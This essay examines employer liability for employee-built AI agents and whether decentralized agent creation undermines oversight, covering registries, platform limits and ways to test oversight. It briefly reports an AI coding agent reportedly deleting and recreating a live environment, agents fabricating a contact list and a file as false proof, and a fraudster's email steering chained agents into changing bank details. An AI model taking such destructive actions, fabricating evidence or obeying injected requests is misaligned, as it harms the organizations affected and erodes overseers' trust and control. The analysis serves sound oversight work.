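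A company can't easily defend itself by saying it didn't know what an employee was doing. In a 2023 case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen, the Court of Justice held that regulators can fine a company under the GDPR only for intentional or negligent infringements. But it also held that a company is responsible for infringements by anyone acting on its behalf in the course of its business, even if management didn't know about them. In 2024 the court added that a controller can't avoid paying compensation merely by showing that someone acting under its authority caused the damage. Under Britain's Equality Act, employers are similarly responsible for discrimination by employees at work, even if they didn't know about it, but they have a defense if they took all reasonable steps to prevent it.

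The AI Act's treatment of an agent the employer didn't know about is less certain. The employer could argue that it wasn't using the system "under its authority" if no one in charge knew the system existed. This argument is weak when the recruiter worked in the company's own builder, on company data, to fill a company vacancy. It would be stronger if the recruiter had used a personal account against a clear rule. No court is likely to settle the question before the duties begin to apply.

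An employer's efforts to find its employees' agents therefore matter more than whether it knew about a particular one. Regulators weigh negligence and preventive measures when they set a GDPR fine. A company that trained its recruiters, searched its platform's registry and still missed one agent is in a much better position than one that never looked. If ignorance were a complete excuse, companies would have a reason not to keep an inventory of agents.

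### Blaming the maker

The employer can still discipline the recruiter, and in some countries it can try to recover part of its loss from them, though employment law often limits how much. German labor courts, for example, generally make employees pay nothing for slight negligence, part of the loss for ordinary negligence, and all of it mostly in cases of gross negligence or intent. Few recruiters could pay a large claim anyway.

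Whether it is fair to blame an agent's maker depends on what they knew and could have done. Someone who built the ranking agent after the legal department had said no, or lied about it during an audit, deserves some blame. The recruiter in this example did neither. The company supplied the agent builder, encouraged people to use it, and never mentioned that ranking applicants was legally different from summarizing a meeting. Recognizing that difference takes legal knowledge that the recruiter wasn't hired for, and even specialist lawyers disagree about similar cases.

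Punishing the maker might make others more careful, but it might also discourage them from reporting agents that the company's registry can't list. The US Federal Aviation Administration has faced the same conflict. It generally waives penalties for pilots who report their own inadvertent violations within ten days, if no crime or accident was involved, because it values the information more than the fine. An employer could similarly make a one-time amnesty for unreported agents permanent and extend it to mistakes, while still disciplining makers who conceal something or ignore a direct instruction. This wouldn't reduce what the company owes the rejected applicants, but the company would learn about the agent sooner, perhaps while it could still reread the other 280 applications.

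## Whether decentralized creation undermines oversight

An employer is usually answerable for the recruiter's ranking agent even if nobody in charge knew about it, but that liability doesn't help anyone find the agent or switch it off. People who oversee AI in large companies worry about such agents. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and other experts at companies expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives. They describe "agent sprawl", in which employees create thousands of agents that nobody monitors. Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Their interviewees described fears more than incidents, but the fears are specific enough to set out as an argument and test.

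### The argument

1. An organization has oversight of a system only if it can know that the system exists, judge it, stop it and hold someone answerable for it.
2. When anyone can build agents, they multiply and change faster than a central team can know or judge them.
3. Makers cannot stand in for the central team, because they lack the skill, the independence or the incentive.
4. Platform controls do not make up the difference.

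Therefore, decentralized creation undermines oversight.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises cover the central team, the makers and the platform, but other people, such as a purchasing manager or a maker in another department, could review the clerk's supplier agent. The argument works only if they can't review it either.

### What oversight requires

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes meaningful human oversight as the ability to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. This description covers knowing about an agent and stopping it. Judging the agent's changes also matters, because a company that can't tell a correct change from a wrong one won't know when to stop the agent. Someone should also be answerable for the agent, since otherwise nobody in particular has a reason to watch it.

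Each of the four abilities comes in degrees, and an agent needs oversight in proportion to the harm it could do, which is the idea behind risk tiers. Without this allowance, the standard may seem too strict. No company has judged every spreadsheet its staff rely on, yet few people would say that companies have no oversight of their finance departments. Close oversight of every agent would also be expensive, and *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the cost can undermine the main benefit of agents, which is that they work autonomously.

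This reply keeps the standard but makes it harder to conclude that decentralized creation undermines oversight. That conclusion now requires evidence that the organization cannot find, judge or stop the agents that could do serious harm, or cannot hold anyone accountable for them. Evidence that most agents go unreviewed is no longer enough.

### Whether agents outrun the central team

On an approved platform, the central team can know about every agent. Five weeks after the Pentagon's builder launched, an official told Breaking Defense how many agents staff had built and how often people had used them. Nobody could have given those figures for the department's spreadsheets, so in this respect employees' agents are easier to oversee than the software employees built before.

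But a list of agents doesn't show whether they work properly. People have to judge that, and the Pentagon has few assigned to such work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The agents did not cause this shortage, since staff could not build them until a month later. But even ten people would be far too few to review each of the first 103,000 agents.

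Agents can also get worse without anyone editing them, for example after a model update. In *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, Levy and Berger (2026) observe that an agent looks to its user like a spreadsheet but behaves more like a live online service. A registry that records only the maker's edits would not show this decline.

Decentralized creation therefore undermines an organization's ability to judge the agents its employees build. It also undermines the organization's ability to know about those agents when employees build them with outside services, but not when they use an approved platform.

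### Whether makers can stand in

Levy and Berger describe an agent that non-engineers had built in the legal department of a major aerospace company. When it began to handle sensitive work, someone asked how anyone would notice if it stopped working correctly and who would be alerted, but nobody knew. The makers were experts in their field, but they had no training in keeping software reliable and no reason to get any.

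Defenders of open creation can reply that makers know the work best, and that engineers' agents fail too. The best-known example is an outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in December 2025. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* gives both the Financial Times's account and Amazon's. The newspaper, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

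Amazon blames "user error", a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon does not say in its statement whether Kiro deleted anything.

The Financial Times reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Amazon said only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI was not the cause.

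Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the user, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. The argument about makers doesn't depend on which account is right, because in both, engineers at one of the world's largest software companies let a tool run with more access than it should have had. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Other evidence suggests that engineers struggle to control agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that professional developers felt they had little control over their agents even after setting limits in advance. Some worked in isolated test environments because they could "never know" for certain what an agent would do. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 files of standing instructions for agents working on software projects. Only 14.5% specified security or governance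 constraints, although some teams may have enforced limits elsewhere.

The evidence suggests that skill is not enough to make an agent safe. Amazon's response suggests that even skilled people need someone else to check their work, and the clerk lacks that check too. The premise is therefore stronger if it is based on the lack of independent review rather than makers' lack of skill. Nobody has compared the failure rates of clerks' and engineers' agents, so the evidence doesn't show that both groups build equally safe ones.

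Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials at six German public agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Compliance units there typically approved projects when they started or changed, rather than overseeing them continuously. Some interviewees said they cut back their plans before showing them to those units. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents produce too many events for this arrangement, so the departments that use them must do much of the oversight, with central coordination. Within a department, a colleague of the agent's builder could provide some independence.

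This is the best answer to the claim that nobody else can do the job, but the evidence for it is weak. The interviewees all came from a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so they may have been unusually interested in it. They also described colleagues who were already overworked and saw such duties as a burden. A purchasing manager who wants the supplier inbox cleared has much the same incentive to approve the agent quickly as the clerk does.

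Levy and Berger propose a way for makers to contribute without becoming engineers. The maker states what the agent should do, which sources it needs and what a good result looks like. Software turns this into a "readiness contract", a list of conditions. It checks them on a schedule and alerts the owner when one fails. For the supplier agent, one condition might be that it never changes a bank account in response to a test message from an unknown address.

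Levy and Berger's prototype, a custom GPT, gave the expected result in all six test scenarios, which included a missing source document and an agent without an owner. But they wrote both the scenarios and the expected results, and they did not measure how many real failures the tool would miss. It can't check settings that nobody shows it, and it could itself break when its model changes. A maker who never thought of fraud is also unlikely to include a fraudulent message in the tests.

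### Limits that bind every agent

The platform can enforce the same limits on every agent, whatever its maker knows. If an administrator stops agents from writing to payment data, the restriction applies to 5,000 agents as easily as to one, including agents that nobody has built yet. Human reviewers could not cover that many agents as quickly. In Elsayed and Jones's survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic blocks on agents that violate policy as critical or highly critical, although this reflects what executives want and is not evidence of how well such blocks work.

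But an agent can stay within enforced limits and still have a purpose that isn't sensible. The recruiter's agent only has to read applications and write a list, and most data policies would allow both. Bargury makes a related point about inherited permissions. Platforms reassure customers that an automation can do only what its user could do by hand, but a person can decide that a permitted action is a bad idea.

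An agent can also cause harm by combining actions that are each permitted. For example, an agent allowed to read salary records and post in a team's chat could leak salaries by doing one after the other. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that ordinary access control won't reliably detect this, and proposes exact rules for the whole sequence of an agent's steps. Someone would still have to anticipate which sequences are harmful.

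An agent's purpose can still matter after the platform has limited the damage it can do. It hardly matters for an agent that summarizes meetings badly, but the recruiter's agent does harm through people who act on its list, and no limit on connectors can prevent that.

Even the ability to stop an agent depends on timing. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. Disabling the supplier agent, for example, doesn't bring back a payment that has already gone to a fraudster. Platform controls make up for much of the central team's lost ability to stop agents if someone has set the limits beforehand, but they do little to restore its ability to judge them.

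### Two companies compared

Suppose two companies are the same size. The closed company allows only 50 agents, and its central team has fully reviewed them all. Some of its employees also use AI services privately for work, but the company doesn't know how many do. The open company gives everyone an agent builder. Its registry lists 5,000 agents and their makers, and the platform prevents every agent from changing payment data. Its central team has reviewed 100 of the agents.

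| Ability | Closed company | Open company | Which has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know | All 50 approved agents, but not the private ones | All 5,000 on the platform, and perhaps a few private ones it has missed | Open, unless the closed company has almost no private use |
| Judge | All 50 in depth, none of the private ones | 100 in depth, only the settings of the rest | Closed, if private agents can't do much |
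| Stop | Any of the 50 at once, private ones only if it can find and cut off their access | Any or all of the 5,000 at once | Open |
| Hold answerable | An owner for each of the 50, and whoever it catches using a private agent | A named maker for each agent, though some have left or never understood the risk | Open, narrowly |

The open company does better on three of the four abilities, but a single unreviewed agent that can do great harm could outweigh those advantages.

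The result depends largely on what private agents can reach. If the closed company blocks outside services from connecting to its mail and databases, employees can do little in private beyond pasting text into a chatbot. The company then has better oversight of nearly everything that can change a record. If employees can connect those services themselves, a private copy of the supplier agent could run with the clerk's full rights, and the company would have no list of such agents, no limits on them and no log of their actions. In the opinion piece *Shadow AI Is Exposing the Same Failures Teams Have Ignored For Years*, Arko-Adjei (2026) warns that restriction alone can have this effect, and the research on bans offers some support.

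The open company's oversight depends most on which 100 agents the team has reviewed. If exact rules picked out the riskiest 2%, one full-time reviewer could examine them all in 25 weeks, at ten hours each. If the team reviewed whichever agents their makers volunteered, it probably spent most of its time on harmless ones.

Both companies are better organized than many real ones. A company with 5,000 agents that nobody has listed or restricted would do worse than either on every ability, and Elsayed and Jones's interviewees fear something close to this.

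### Risks that no single review would catch

Even if the open company reviewed all 5,000 agents, it could miss risks that come from having so many. Suppose the builder lets every agent reply to outside senders by default, and this gives each agent a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking data in a year. A reviewer could reasonably accept that risk for any one agent. But if leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year across 5,000 agents is 39%.

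Flaws in agents built by different people may not be independent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that one flaw can repeat identically across many agents that share a specification. Suppose a company has 5,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If their makers work independently, about 50 agents will have one. If everyone copies the same template, there is a 99% chance that no agent has the flaw and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of flawed agents is the same, but 5,000 agents failing together could halt much of the company's work.

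One advantage of a shared flaw is that the company may be able to fix it everywhere at once. Microsoft responded to the Power Apps leaks by changing a default setting. The central team should therefore review templates and defaults more closely than it reviews most individual agents.

Agents that look safe on their own can also be unsafe when linked. Suppose the supplier agent can no longer edit bank details, but someone in accounting builds a payments agent that can. The payments agent accepts requests only from inside the company. If the supplier agent can call it, though, a fraudster's email to the supplier agent may still lead to a change in the bank details. The payments agent is then a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority to carry out a stranger's request. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent in such a chain only the rights its task needs, and checking at every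 sensitive action that the request is properly authorized.

Reviewers can't examine every combination. Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs, and 5,000 form about 12.5 million. Most pairs never interact, so the platform could block calls between agents unless someone has approved the link.

Agents can also affect one another without calling each other. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. An agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a fitting name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Newer models may be less likely to do this. But office agents also share folders, and a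 reviewer who looks at only one agent won't see what others leave in them.

Links between agents also make them harder to stop. If an agent has started others to help with its task, those agents may keep running after someone shuts down the first, so Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down the first agent automatically stop the others. When linked agents cause harm, it can also be impossible to say which one caused it, because each took a reasonable step. The company should therefore decide in advance who is accountable for the whole process.

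These risks are still partly hypothetical. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that in mid-2026 few organizations deliberately connected their agents, apart from coding tools that divide up their own work. Engineers' agents can fail in the same ways, but open creation adds to the risk because it produces more agents, and their makers may not know of one another.

### What the argument can support

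The claim that decentralized creation undermines oversight is too broad, but several narrower claims are defensible. The best supported is that open creation produces so many agents that it is impractical for a central team to review each one before release. Even people who favor open creation, such as Bargury, can accept this. Robert Malpass at the Pentagon, who told a conference "I'm on team 'Go Fast'", could too, since the department never planned to review each agent by hand.

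Another reasonable conclusion is that open creation undermines oversight when nobody lists the agents or limits their access. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees are close to this view. Nearly all of them wanted an inventory first, which suggests they think organizations can regain much of the oversight they have lost.

Schmitz and colleagues propose that departments and the central team share the work. In *Business-managed IT*, Hausladen and Sylla (2020) draw on 21 articles about earlier kinds of software to identify seven factors for dividing it. A department should take more responsibility when a system is specific to its work, when requirements are uncertain and when its staff understand IT. The IT department should take more when a system is risky, widely used or closely connected to others, and when IT staff know the department's work.

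By these factors, purchasing should write the supplier agent's rules, but the central team should control its access because the agent is risky and connects to both mail and the supplier database. Two quantitative studies support considering how widely people use a system, but the evidence on risk is mixed. The articles also focus more on how companies have divided responsibility than on whether the division worked.

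A more skeptical view is that agents are hard to oversee no matter who builds them. *Regulating AI Agents* attributes the difficulty of oversight to agents' speed and scale and to people's limited understanding of how agents make decisions. If these are the main causes, letting only engineers build agents would reduce the number of agents but leave each one about as hard to oversee.

### Evidence that would decide

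To test the skeptical view, researchers could compare serious incidents among employee-built and engineer-built agents that have similar access, triggers and workloads. If the rates were about the same, the case for restricting who may build agents would be weak. If employees' agents failed much more often, researchers could check whether an independent review removed the difference. They can't settle this from public records yet. Reid and colleagues point out that incident databases capture mostly failures that became public.

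Companies could measure the four abilities directly. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into the work that human overseers check and counting how many they catch. That tests judging, and a company could test the rest in a similar way:

- **Know:** Plant 20 harmless test agents, some of them on outside services, and see how many the central team finds in a month. If it finds all 20, it can be 95% confident that it would find at least 86% of similar agents.
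- **Stop:** Pick agents at random, order them stopped, and time how long it takes until they and any agents they started have lost access.
- **Hold answerable:** Call the listed owners of 100 random agents and ask what each agent can change.

A company about to introduce a builder could learn even more by drawing lots to decide which departments get access first, then running the same tests in all of them for six months. It would also need to search mail and network logs for private agents, both in departments with access and in those still waiting, because open creation may improve oversight mainly by giving people less reason to build elsewhere.
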